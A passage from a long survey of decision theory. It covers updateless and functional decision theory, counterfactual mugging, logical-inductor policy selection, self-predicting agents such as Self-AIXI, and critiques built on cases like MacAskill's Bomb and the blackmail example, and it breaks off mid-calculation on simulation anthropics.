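The agent's answer to "tails" determines what the agent does in the first line and what Omega predicts in the second. An agent who updates on tails deletes the second line before choosing, but an updateless agent keeps it because its answer still affects that line.

This case is harder to accept than the transparent boxes, where the agent that leaves the thousand still gets a million. Here the agent that pays loses $100 and gets nothing in return. The $4,950 is an average over two outcomes, and the agent already knows that the good one didn't happen.

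A commenter on Nesov's post imagined the reverse predictor, "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. If the agent's prior gives probability a to meeting Omega and b to meeting No-mega, the policy of paying is worth $4,950a and the policy of refusing is worth $10,000b. An updateless agent therefore pays only if its prior makes Omega at least about twice as likely as No-mega. Another commenter replied that once Omega has appeared, it almost certainly exists, but an updateless agent doesn't use that fact to rank policies. So two updateless agents with different priors may choose differently when they meet the same Omega, even if they now agree about all the facts.

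### Boxes, cities and a table of verdicts

When an agent has nothing to observe, its policy is a single act. With the $10 and $100 boxes, an agent gets $10 if its policy is to take A and $100 if its policy is to take B, so an updateless agent takes B. If it has taken A on 19 of the last 20 occasions, that record is an observation, and its policy could depend on the record. But no such policy is better than taking B whatever the record, so the agent still takes B on the next occasion.

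An updateless agent doesn't escape Death, who has almost certainly foreseen its policy. When the journey lowers its payoff by 1, it stays in Damascus, as an EDT agent does. It can do better only if it has a source of chance that Death can't predict, such as a coin. MacDermott and colleagues treat randomness as something the agent observes before it acts, so its policy can depend on how the coin lands. The policy "stay on heads, flee on tails" has an expected payoff of 4.5 wherever Death is waiting, compared with 0.1 for staying, so an updateless agent with such a coin would toss it.

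The table assumes that there is no such coin, and that in the mugging the prior favours Omega sufficiently over No-mega.

| Case | CDT | EDT | Updateless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | take both | take one | take one |
| Transparent boxes, million in view | take both | take both | take one |
| Identical prisoners | confess | stay silent | stay silent, but confess in the causal version |
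| Letter about the scandal | refuse | pay | refuse |
| Card game with a Low card | show it | show it | hide it |
| Counterfactual mugging after tails | refuse | refuse | pay |
| $10 and $100 boxes | A if more than 91% sure of taking A, B if less sure | B | B |
| Death in Damascus, journey costs 1 | no stable choice | stay | stay |

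## How can the prior be ignorant of the agent's own decision?

An updateless agent ranks policies without using its observations, but it may know its own decision without having observed anything. An ideal Bayesian reasoner is logically omniscient, meaning that it gives probability 1 to every logical truth, including truths about what any given program will do. If such an agent knows its own code, its prior already gives probability 1 to the policy it will follow. Every other policy has probability 0, so probabilities conditional on it are 0/0, which is undefined.

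One remedy is to require the agent's model to give every act a positive probability, as Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) do in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* for agents that are part of the environment they model. They accept that the model then differs from reality, since the agent follows a fixed rule. But this requirement only describes the prior the agent needs, without explaining how an agent that knows its own code could come to have it.

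The prior could be ignorant of the agent's decision because the agent hasn't yet had time to work it out. In the same way, most people don't know offhand whether 1,003 is prime, although the answer follows from logic.

### Choosing a policy at an early stage of thought

In 2016 Garrabrant and four colleagues described a reasoner of this kind, the logical inductor. It assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences, including sentences about what programs do, and revises them as it runs. It works like a market in which simple programs called traders buy and sell tickets that pay a dollar if a sentence is true. The price of a ticket is the sentence's probability. The inductor sets prices so that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum.

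This standard is weaker than the usual one. Bayesians often defend the laws of probability by pointing out that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) note in *Understanding Trust* that this argument assumes a bookmaker who knows exactly as much as you do. If the bookmaker had worked out more logical consequences than you, they could always take your money. A logical inductor therefore only has to be hard to exploit.

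*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, which Demski posted online in 2017, uses a logical inductor to choose policies. Suppose the agent has time to run the inductor to stage n. By then the inductor may have worked out things that the agent would do better not to know when it chooses its policy. So the agent does this instead:

1. It runs the inductor to an earlier stage, f(n).
2. It uses the probabilities from that stage to estimate the expected utility of each policy on a list. A policy here is a program that takes in the probabilities from stage n and returns an act.
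3. It adopts the policy with the highest estimate.
4. It runs the inductor on to stage n and does what the policy prescribes for the probabilities it finds there.

The agent treats the later probabilities as an observation. It can still make full use of them, because one policy on the list is to take whichever act looks best under them. It also occasionally tries policies at random, so in the five-and-ten problem it eventually learns that taking the ten pays more.

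Demski argues for going back to an early stage of reasoning by comparing the agent with a person who invents a decision problem. The inventor can imagine putting different agents into the problem and compare how they do. An agent inside the problem is one particular program, so it is much less clear what it would mean for that program to act differently. At an early stage, however, the agent hasn't yet worked out which policy it will follow, so it can compare policies much as the inventor does. Each stage gives a somewhat different comparison, and Demski doesn't think any of them is the correct one.

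### When the agent can simulate its predictor

Agent Simulates Predictor is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor, the reverse of most versions. The agent can run the predictor's whole calculation and learn the prediction before it chooses. Once it knows what is in the opaque box, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. But even a weak predictor can work out that such an agent will take both, so it leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets less than it would have with less time to think.

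Policy selection solves this if the stages come in the right order. Suppose the agent chooses its policy at stage 100, the predictor stops at stage 10,000, and the agent acts at stage 1,000,000, so the predictor has time to retrace the choice of policy. At stage 100 the agent can't yet simulate the predictor, but it can expect the prediction to match whatever policy it adopts, so it adopts one-boxing. By stage 1,000,000 it can calculate that the million is there, but it still leaves the thousand behind because its policy doesn't depend on that calculation.

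The best policy depends on the predictor's rule. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% confident of one-boxing, the agent does best to one-box just over 95% of the time. It then always gets the million and gets the thousand nearly 5% of the time, for an average of almost $1,000,050. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to its confidence, an agent that one-boxes with probability q gets

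1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − q) = 1,000 + 999,000q

This is highest when q is 1, so the agent should always one-box.

### Too late or too early

If the agent chooses its policy at stage 20,000 instead, it may already know the prediction. If it does, it has no reason to adopt one-boxing, and the predictor leaves the box empty.

In another of Demski's examples, a creator examines an agent's code and runs the agent only if it would plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting to never existing. If it chooses its policy before it knows whether it exists, it plants. But if it infers that it exists before choosing a policy, whether from its sense data or from an axiom about itself, it won't see any reason to plant, and so the creator won't run it.

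Choosing too early is also a mistake. A logical inductor's first prices can be almost anything, because the traders haven't had time to correct them, so a policy based on them may be absurd. Suppose Omega, the predictor in counterfactual mugging, uses a digit of π instead of a coin. The agent pays only if it chooses its policy before it can calculate the digit. If the digit is easy to calculate, the agent has to choose very early, when it also takes many stranger possibilities seriously.

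Demski has no rule for finding the right stage, and calls the method "just a dirty trick". Richard Ngo suggested in a comment using a still earlier stage to pick it, but someone would then have to choose that earlier stage. The agent also can't keep thinking about which policy to follow once it has one, although some policies may themselves consider what other policies would do.

### When the choice looks like a sign of something else

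Even a prior that is uncertain about the decision may correlate it with facts that the decision doesn't affect. Everitt and colleagues describe a parasite that makes people fond of cats and also has unpleasant effects. If you are handed a kitten, petting it is a sign of the illness but doesn't cause it, as with eating Coco's chocolate.

Suppose that 20% of people have the parasite, and that 90% of infected people and 30% of healthy people would pet the kitten. Petting the kitten adds 1 to your utility, and being infected subtracts 10. If your prior applies these figures to you, the probability that you are infected is 0.18/0.42, or about 43%, if you pet the kitten, and 0.02/0.58, or about 3%, if you don't. Your expected utility is therefore about −3.3 if you pet the kitten and about −0.3 if you don't. Choosing from the prior doesn't help, because the correlation comes from the prior.

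However, the figures may not apply to you. If you decide by this calculation, you will refuse whether or not you are infected, so your refusal is no evidence about your health. But a prior that included this fact would give your refusal probability 1, and conditioning on the other act would again give 0/0. If the prior instead gives both acts positive probability, the expected value of the unexpected act depends on which causes of that act the prior makes likely, as in the cosmic ray case.

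Everitt and colleagues distinguish conditioning on a whole policy from conditioning on the next act alone. Conditioning on a whole policy can extend the error to other choices. If your policy includes petting a kitten next week, conditioning on that policy raises the probability you assign to being infected today, which may affect whether you buy medicine.

Random exploration can correct some of these beliefs, but *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* gives a case in which exploration causes the trouble. An agent would like to cross a bridge. A troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses as part of its random exploration, and otherwise does nothing. The agent should therefore cross whenever it isn't exploring. Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the result is bad". Demski sketches an argument from Löb's theorem:

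1. Suppose that B has a proof, and that the agent crosses.
2. With a proof of B, the inductor gives crossing a low expected utility, so the agent wouldn't choose to cross.
3. It must therefore be exploring, and the troll blows up the bridge.
4. So if B has a proof, B is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, B has a proof.

The agent eventually finds the proof. After that it crosses only when it explores, and the bridge blows up each time. Crossing is then a sign of exploring, much as taking the ten was a sign of damaged circuits. Demski says he hasn't checked the argument in detail. If it is right, choosing the policy at an earlier stage only delays the failure, because f(n) keeps growing and the agent eventually finds the proof by that stage too.

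### Possibilities the prior leaves out

An agent that chooses early may also have failed to think of an important possibility. *Open-minded updatelessness* discusses what such an agent should do when it later thinks of that possibility. The post raises the concern that artificial agents might rush to commit before their rivals do, and so commit while they know very little.

Its main example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. The other driver predicts Alice perfectly and moves first, either swerving or daring (driving straight on). Alice sees his move before making hers. Suppose she gets 10 if only she dares, 5 if both swerve, 0 if only she swerves, and −40 if they crash. If her policy is to dare whatever he does, he swerves and she gets 10, but if she would swerve on seeing him dare, he dares and she gets 0. An updateless Alice therefore adopts the policy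 of always daring.

Now suppose he dares. Alice hadn't expected this, and it occurs to her that some drivers are reckless and dare whatever she would do. If she is "closed-minded", she sticks to her policy and crashes. If she is "open-minded", she asks what prior she should have started with, had she thought of reckless drivers, and follows the best policy by that prior. If c is the prior probability of a reckless driver, always daring is worth

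10(1 − c) − 40c = 10 − 50c

The policy of swerving when the other driver dares is worth 0, so Alice should swerve if c is above 20%. If c is 10%, even an open-minded Alice drives on and crashes, although by then the other driver must be the reckless kind.

If c is 30%, she swerves, but a normal driver can exploit this by daring so that she thinks of reckless drivers. She then gets 0, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 10 from him. The post shows that an agent can't always both follow the best policy by its revised prior and avoid this kind of exploitation. The post favours following the best policy, which seems right, since always daring is worth −5 when c is 30%.

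It is harder to say what the revised prior should be. On one popular view, Alice should give the new possibility some credence and keep the ratios between her old credences the same. Critics answer that thinking of a new possibility can also give her evidence about the old ones, which could change those ratios.

### A policy that never learns

Demski's *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* extends counterfactual mugging to show what can happen if an agent never revises its prior. Omega asks the agent for $100 every week, always because the same coin toss landed tails. Had it landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 for every week in which the agent would have paid on tails. Under the prior, paying has an expected value of $4,950 each week, so an updateless agent never stops. After a hundred weeks it has paid $10,000.

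Demski also argues that the usual verdict on counterfactual mugging depends on a convenient prior. An agent that has to learn what world it lives in needs a broad prior, which will include some very odd worlds. Suppose it assigns probability one half to living on Earth, where Omega is, and one half to living in a world of lizards who pay R dollars to anyone whose policy is to refuse Omega. Paying Omega is then worth 0.5 × $4,950 = $2,475, and refusing is worth 0.5R dollars. If R is more than 4,950, the agent refuses Omega, no matter how much evidence it has that it lives on Earth.

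Demski considers a rule called Eventual Learning. The agent still follows UDT, but its prior gradually takes in past observations until each one is included. It can pay Omega for the first few weeks and stop once its prior includes the toss. A critic in the post's imagined dialogue objects that the agent departs from ordinary updating only when it has a good reason, and that Eventual Learning makes it ignore that reason. Demski answers that a reason is only as good as the prior it comes from. This answer is convincing about the lizards, but less so about the coin, because nobody doubts that it was fair.

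An updateless agent can learn without such a rule if the predictor takes the same evidence into account. In an example from Demski and colleagues, Omega asks you for $10 if a coin lands heads, and gives you $100 on tails if you would have paid on heads. The coin has an unknown bias, and you see some practice tosses first. If Omega considers only what you would do after the tosses you actually saw, the best policy is to estimate the bias and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages what you would do over all the practice tosses you might have seen, the best policy is to pay regardless of what you saw.

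### Agents that learn to predict themselves

*Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, a 2019 follow-up to the policy-selection post, adds that UDT lacks tools for coordinating several agents, and suggests that this is connected to its difficulties with logical uncertainty. Other researchers start from agents that predict each other, and let each agent learn about its own behaviour the way it learns about everything else.

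The starting point is AIXI, an idealised learner that Marcus Hutter described in 2000. Its prior covers a class of environments that includes every computable one, and gives more weight to simpler ones. AIXI isn't computable itself, so its prior leaves out environments that contain other AIXIs. In such an environment, its beliefs lack a "grain of truth", meaning that they give the true environment zero probability. Adding the missing agents to the prior changes what AIXI does, so the other agents' priors need changing too, and so on.

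*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) solves this problem with a reflective oracle. This is an imaginary device that answers questions such as "Will this program output 1 with a probability above one half?", even if the program consults the oracle. If the probability is exactly one half, the oracle may answer at random. Suppose contrary Bob is a program that asks the oracle what he will do and then does the opposite. The oracle answers yes half the time, so Bob outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and neither answer is wrong.

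Wyeth and colleagues use such an oracle to construct a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to reasonable priors over the class. They prove that players with such priors who repeat a known game forever come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. A computer can approximate some of these oracles as closely as one likes, but with no way to tell how close it has come. The result also requires all the players to use the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues admit is hard to justify.

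Wyeth and colleagues apply the construction to Self-AIXI, an agent Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023. Self-AIXI has one set of beliefs about its environment and another about its own policy. To evaluate an act, it supposes that it does the act now and then behaves as it predicts it will. So its predictions of its own behaviour affect how it values its present options, as they do for a sophisticated chooser like Professor Procrastinate. Catt and colleagues had argued that Self-AIXI would come to act like AIXI, but they assumed that its actual policy was among those it considered possible. Wyeth and colleagues prove that this assumption can hold. Another technical assumption, about how the agent behaves after acts it wouldn't normally choose, remains unproved.

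In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) combine the two sets of beliefs. Their "embedded Bayesian agent" has a prior over whole universes, each of which specifies what the agent does and what it observes. It updates on its own actions as well as its observations, so an action can be evidence about the rest of the universe. It can therefore stay silent, as a follower of EDT does, when it meets an exact copy of itself in the prisoners' situation.

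These agents avoid 0/0 because Meulemans and colleagues require the prior to give every possible history a positive probability, a condition they call a "grain of uncertainty". The agent can then compare policies by what it expects to observe after each act. An agent that plans fully ahead doesn't use its self-model in this comparison, so it ignores its forecast of its own act. An agent that plans only a few steps ahead uses its self-model to predict what it will do beyond those steps.

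The main convergence theorem assumes that the prior also contains a grain of truth about the universe, including the agent. The agent's predictions then almost surely become accurate, and its self-model comes to match its policy. Meulemans and colleagues also construct priors that meet this condition. An embedded agent learns to predict itself from its history, unlike a program that deduces its action from its code.

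The theorem guarantees accurate predictions only about the consequences of acts the agent takes. An agent that never takes the ten may go on believing that only a damaged agent would take it. These agents also update on everything they see, so in a one-off choice between the transparent boxes they would take both. They show how an agent can have consistent beliefs about its own choices, but they don't provide a prior for UDT.

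### Knowing the procedure but not its result

In *Understanding Trust*, the agent instead knows how it decides but not what it will decide. Demski and colleagues study when an agent's properties "tile", meaning that the agent has no motive to change them over time.

If the world is fair, meaning that a policy's expected utility depends only on its outward behaviour, then the version of UDT that ranks whole policies provably never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. This is because any policy that involves rewriting the agent has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way without any rewriting. But such an agent settles every response in one enormous calculation, whereas any realistic agent must trust later decisions that it can't yet foresee.

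Demski and colleagues therefore turn to Dai's first version, which chooses one response at a time. An agent of this kind can choose badly because of what it predicts about itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, and its memory of the first press is erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it 80% likely that it presses red on the other occasion, pressing red has an expected value of 0.8 × $5 = $4, and pressing green 0.2 × $10 = $2. It presses red both times, as it predicted, and would have a good reason to rewrite itself, since it gets $5 when it could have had $10.

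Their main theorem rules out such cases with five assumptions:

- **Limited Self-Modification:** an act of rewriting changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and the new response can't be a further act of rewriting.
- **Fine-Grained Fairness:** rewriting a response is worth the same as only appearing to rewrite it, on the supposition that the agent would give the new response anyway.
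- **Action Coordination:** the agent is certain that the response it ranks highest on its own is also part of the best pair of responses.
- **Faith in Joint Argmax:** if the agent supposes that it will give whichever response belongs to the best pair, it expects to do at least as well as it would with the best pair it could name.
- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure:** the agent is certain that it will do whatever its decision rule ranks highest.

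In symbols, with π*(o) for the agent's response to observation o, p for its prior and u for its utility, the last assumption is

p( π*(o) = argmax_a E_p(u | π*(o) = a) ) = 1

Here "argmax" denotes the act a with the highest expected utility. The agent is certain that the equation holds but does not know which act the right-hand side denotes, so it can still assign every act a positive probability.

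Given these assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Suppose an agent in the desert considers altering its circuits so that it is sure to pay the driver. By Fine-Grained Fairness, this is worth no more than leaving the circuits alone and supposing that it will pay. That is worth no more than the best pair of responses, and by the next two assumptions the agent expects to do at least as well if it later gives whatever response its rule ranks highest. The agent is already certain that it will do this, so it gains nothing by altering its circuits.

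Demski and colleagues call their results sketches and point out several weaknesses. The limits on rewriting are severe, and faith in Joint Argmax is a strong assumption because it requires the agent to know how good its later choice will be without knowing what it will choose. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

The theorem also assumes a suitable prior without constructing one. Demski and colleagues hope to get one from a modified logical inductor. UDT would then have to treat the inductor's later probabilities as possible observations, but a sentence listing them all is longer than any sentence to which the inductor has yet assigned a probability. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a way to assign probabilities to such sentences, so that each change in the inductor's probabilities counts as an ordinary Bayesian update. His conditions still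 allow an inductor that assigns probability 1 to its probabilities never changing. When they did change, it would have to condition on something to which it had assigned probability zero.

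## Is it rational to stick to the policy once the forecast is known?

An updateless agent sometimes knowingly makes itself worse off because the act is part of the best policy. With the transparent boxes it leaves a thousand dollars behind, and in counterfactual mugging it hands over a hundred. The philosopher William MacAskill describes a case in which it would have to give up its life.

### The bomb in the left box

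In Bomb, a case from MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), you must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right costs you $100. Taking Left is free, but if there is a bomb in it, you will burn to death. A long-dead predictor simulated you to find out which box you would take. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted you would take Right, and otherwise left it empty. She makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) cases. She has left you a note saying that she predicted you would take Right, so there is a bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your behaviour again.

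The note contains a forecast of your own behaviour, "you will take Right". Under both CDT and EDT you should take Right, making the forecast true, because losing $100 is better than burning to death. MacAskill argues that under functional decision theory (FDT) you should take Left.

Let D be the sum of money whose loss would be as bad for you as dying this way. If your policy is to take Left, Left contains a bomb only if the predictor made a mistake, so your expected loss under the prior is D/10²⁴. If your policy is to take Right, you lose $100. Left is therefore the better policy unless D is more than 100 × 10²⁴ = 10²⁶ dollars, which is far more than all the money in the world. People accept much greater risks of death when they drive across town to save $100. Given the note, however, you lose D if you take Left and $100 if you take Right.

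MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, if you are certain what each option will give you, you should choose the one that gives you the most. MacAskill says one could state a similar principle for near certainty, in reply to the objection that you can never be completely certain there is a bomb in the box. That seems right, since Left would be a terrible choice even if the chance of a bomb were only 99%.

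### What the simulation saw

A commenter on MacAskill's critique points out that the story leaves out something important, namely whether the simulated version of you saw a bomb. Suppose that you would always take Left if you saw that it was empty. Your expected loss then depends on what you would do if you saw a bomb:

| If you see a bomb, you take | Simulated you saw an empty box | Simulated you saw a bomb |
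|---|---|---|
| Left | D/10²⁴ | D/10²⁴ |
| Right | $100/10²⁴ | almost exactly $100 |

If the simulated you saw an empty box, it took Left, so a real bomb can only result from a mistake. Taking Right when you see the bomb doesn't make the predictor more likely to put one there. An updateless agent therefore takes Right, as MacAskill thinks it should. The theories disagree only if the predictor tested how you would respond to a bomb.

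The prior also matters. Suppose it gives one chance in ten thousand that the predictor is a fraud who puts bombs in half of all left boxes at random. The policy of always taking Left then has an expected loss of about 0.0001 × 0.5 × D, where D is the dollar value the agent places on her life. If D is above $2 million, this loss is more than $100, and an updateless agent with that prior takes Right. This doesn't answer MacAskill, who stipulates that the predictor is reliable, but it may help explain why his verdict seems so obvious, since someone who found a bomb in front of her would doubt the predictor's record.

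### Whose information counts?

In a reply to MacAskill, Demski accepts the case as stated and defends taking Left. He says UDT does best in a clear sense, because its policy has the highest expected utility by the agent's own prior. MacAskill describes the problem from the viewpoint of someone who has already seen the bomb, but his description includes the predictor's error rate, which implies that other outcomes were possible. Demski thinks anyone who poses a decision problem should have in mind a definite way of putting agents into it, which he calls the problem's "construction". He judges agents by how well they do in the construction as a whole.

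Suppose 10²⁴ people face Bomb, and all of them would take Left. About one of them burns to death, and the rest lose nothing. If they would all take Right instead, nearly all of them lose $100. Defenders of UDT compare the unlucky Left-taker to a gambler who made an excellent bet and lost. The comparison is imperfect because a gambler who has lost can't withdraw the bet, whereas someone looking at the bomb can still take Right.

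MacAskill also objects to using the prior as the standard. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but have now tasted both and prefer hummus. He argues that avocado is still the better choice by your prior, though you should obviously have the hummus. Demski answers that this confuses a policy with an act. "Eat whichever you turn out to like" has a higher expected utility by the prior than "eat avocado whatever you turn out to like", so an updateless agent has the hummus too. This reply works because, unlike in Bomb, nobody has predicted how you would respond to what you learn.

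Other defences of FDT, such as *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, rely on the claim that the agent and the predictor compute the same function, as you and a calculator do when you both add 34 and 42. But MacAskill points out that a predictor doesn't have to compute anything like your decision procedure. If Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, a predictor can do better than chance just by knowing where you come from. On the most natural reading of FDT, you should then take both boxes, though most people who favour one-boxing don't seem to care how the prediction is made. He also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two machines compute the same function. Suppose a foreign calculator shows a minus sign exactly where yours doesn't. It computes the same function as yours if the sign means "positive" there and a different one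 if it means "negative", although the machine itself is the same either way.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* accepts that FDT may be underdefined, but argues that better-defined variants can do what FDT was meant to do. An updateless evidential agent already avoids these two problems, because it only needs to know how likely each prediction is, given its policy. Its choice of Left in Bomb still needs a defence.

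### A dollar for the blackmailer

Wolfgang Schwarz makes the same complaint in *On Functional Decision Theory*, with a less violent example. You have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and you are certain you will never be in a similar situation again. Under FDT you should refuse, because blackmailers seldom bother people who would refuse. Schwarz finds this insane. "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," he says, because you are already being blackmailed.

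*The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1* uses a calculation to defend refusing. Suppose the blackmailer is wrong about only one person in a googol (10¹⁰⁰) and ruin would cost you $1,000,000. If your policy is to refuse, your expected loss is 10⁶/10¹⁰⁰ = 10⁻⁹⁴ dollars. If your policy is to pay, you are almost certain to lose a dollar. The reasoning is the same as in Bomb, and Schwarz can again reply that the unlikely thing has already happened. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other would accept.

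Defenders of FDT often say that its followers end up better off. Schwarz replies that this depends on which people you compare. Among people facing a blackmailer, those who pay do better than those who refuse. But if you compare whole lives, people known to refuse may do better, because they face fewer blackmailers. Even by that comparison, followers of FDT would do badly in an environment where someone offered them only bad options because they followed FDT.

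In another of Schwarz's examples, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So under FDT he should have children. A follower of CDT whose father also followed FDT has no children and is happier. Defenders of FDT call this comparison unfair, because the follower of CDT owes his existence to a father who followed FDT. If both fathers had followed their sons' theories, the follower of CDT would probably never have been born.

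Schwarz agrees that it can be useful to be someone who resists blackmail, but he would achieve this by changing what the agent wants. A proud man who would rather be ruined than submit can refuse to pay under CDT, and blackmailers who know this will leave him alone. Pride helps much less in Bomb, where the agent would have to mind losing $100 more than burning to death.

### The right act and the right sort of person

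MacAskill similarly concedes that CDT can determine which acts are right without being the best decision procedure. In chess, likewise, checkmate determines who has won, but players do better if they also follow rules of thumb such as not bringing the queen out too early. On a view he calls "global" CDT, one judges acts, rules and characters separately, each by its own effects. It may then be best to be someone who refuses blackmailers, even though refusing is the wrong act once the blackmailer has written to you.

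This removes much of the disagreement. Both sides can agree that it is good to be known as a person who refuses, and that you should become one if you can. The remaining dispute is partly about whether to call the refusal itself "rational", but it is also about what to do, because the person with the bomb in front of her still has to take one of the boxes.

Demski's idea of a construction suggests an argument against MacAskill's compromise. An agent's decisions at different times and in different circumstances normally serve the same purposes, much as an animal's heart and teeth both help keep it alive. Advice that improves one decision but harms the others more is therefore bad for the agent. In counterfactual mugging, refusing on tails saves $100 but costs $10,000 on heads. If both decisions belong to one agent with one set of aims, it is odd to say that the agent made each correctly.

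This argument gives the agent a reason to stick to its policy after hearing a forecast, but only if the agent still cares what would have happened on heads. Someone who cares only about how things actually turned out can reply that refusing takes nothing from anyone who exists. The argument is also hard to apply in practice, because the agent has to know its prior as well as its current beliefs. The inventor of a puzzle can specify the prior, but in real life nobody does this for the agent.

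### Committing too early

The need for a prior is one reason Soto argues, in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), that an agent has to trade the benefits of learning against those of commitment. An agent that learns more can deal with situations it didn't foresee. But if others know it will adapt to whatever it learns about them, they can use this to steer it. An agent that commits early avoids this, but it has to rely on whatever it happened to believe at the time.

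The danger is greatest when two such agents meet. Suppose that two drivers are playing Chicken, each with Alice's payoffs from the previous section. Each can commit to daring now, or wait and swerve, whether or not the other has committed. Suppose each driver's prior makes it 95% likely that the other will wait. By that prior, the two options are worth

Commit: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 40 = 7.5

Wait: 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 0 = 4.75

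Both therefore commit, and they crash. Even thinking about the other driver is risky for such an agent, because it might discover that the other driver will commit and then have a reason to swerve. So it has a motive to commit before it has thought very much.

Soto argues that learning everything first and then deciding which information to use only moves the problem to that later decision. If the decision depends on what the agent has learned, others can steer the agent as before, and if it doesn't, the agent has effectively committed in advance. There are many positions between updating on everything and updating on nothing, but Soto doesn't expect to find a simple rule for choosing among them.

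His argument counts against deciding now to permanently ignore whole classes of forecasts. You might do better to commit to paying the driver in the desert, whose offer you understand, and keep learning from forecasts whose sources you know nothing about yet. But the argument doesn't show that an updateless agent should abandon its policy in Bomb, where the prior is given and there is no rival.

### Binding oneself in advance

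Some philosophers accept that commitments are useful but deny that an agent who hasn't made one should act as if it had. In a 2004 paper, Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne tell a story in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one, faster and faster, so that he finishes within two minutes. The first piece is half the apple, the second a quarter, and so on. Each piece she eats is worth its fraction of the apple to Eve, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden, which is worth −10.

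Taking one more piece never turns a finite number of pieces into an infinite one, so whatever Eve does about the other pieces, she is better off taking the one in front of her. But if she takes them all, she ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, and she can foresee this. If she could irrevocably bind herself to stop after, say, ten pieces, she would get almost the whole apple and stay in Eden. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that there is nothing wrong with Eve's reasoning, and that her trouble is that she can't bind herself.

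Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, turns this into a general claim, the Binding Principle. If a decision theory has counterintuitive results only for agents who can't bind themselves, those results don't count against the theory. He then shows how much it would excuse, using a case that Arntzenius published in 2008. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. The bets on each game pay as follows:

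| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | 1 | −2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −1 | 2 |

Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. A follower of CDT ignores this forecast, because it doesn't change her estimate of what either bet would cause. She bets on the Yankees every time and can expect to be $7 ahead after ten games. A follower of EDT uses the forecast. If she hears that she will win, she expects $2 from betting on the Red Sox and only $1 from the Yankees. If she hears that she will lose, she expects to lose $1 on the Red Sox and $2 on the Yankees. She therefore bets on the Red Sox whatever she hears, and can expect to be $7 behind after ten games.

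If the follower of EDT could bind herself before the predictor spoke, she would choose to bet on the Yankees, gaining $0.70 a game on average instead of losing $0.70. According to the Binding Principle, her losses are therefore no objection to EDT. An updateless evidential agent would bet on the Yankees without having to bind itself.

On the same approach, EDT recommends that you bind yourself to taking Left in Bomb before you read the note, because doing so is excellent evidence that the predictor foresaw Left. If you read the note without having bound yourself, you should take Right. For a follower of CDT, binding helps only if she does it before the predictor runs the simulation, because nothing she does later can affect where the bomb is. Meacham makes the same point about a version of Newcomb's problem in which the prediction is made before the agent is born, so a follower of CDT can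 never bind herself early enough to cause the box to be filled.

Meacham rejects the Binding Principle. He compares it with an older way of excusing decision theories, which appealed to mixed acts (such as choosing by a coin toss), and thinks it fails for similar reasons. A simpler worry is that Eve can't bind herself and still needs to know what to do. Binding would have helped her, but knowing that doesn't help her decide whether to take the next piece.

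### Making the policy the thing that causes

An agent who can't bind herself to a policy might get the same result by evaluating policies instead of individual acts. In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett proposes policy-based causal decision theory, a form of updateless CDT. Because it treats a simulator's prediction as an effect of the agent's policy, it doesn't need to suppose, as FDT does, that a function has a different output.

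If the predictor in Bomb simulated your response to a bomb, this approach favours taking Left, since your policy helped cause her prediction. But this requires a policy to be something that already existed for her to examine. If your policy forms only when you start thinking about the boxes, it can't have influenced a predictor who died long before.

Barnett acknowledges that refusing to condition on what one has seen is counterintuitive, but considers it a virtue when an agent has to give reliable assurances. The driver in the desert can rely on your promise only if arriving in the city won't give you a reason to break it. This is a good reason to set aside what you learn on arrival, but it is less convincing in Bomb, where you have promised nothing and nobody is left to rely on you.

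### Might you be the simulation?

An agent can sometimes reach the best policy while using CDT and updating on everything, if it is unsure where it is. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, start with a Newcomb predictor who simulates the agent perfectly. ("Ex ante" means judged in advance.) If you can't tell whether you are the original or the simulation, you might give each a credence of one half. If you are the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to put the million in the box. If you are the original, it costs you $1,000. Under CDT, one-boxing is then better by

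0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500

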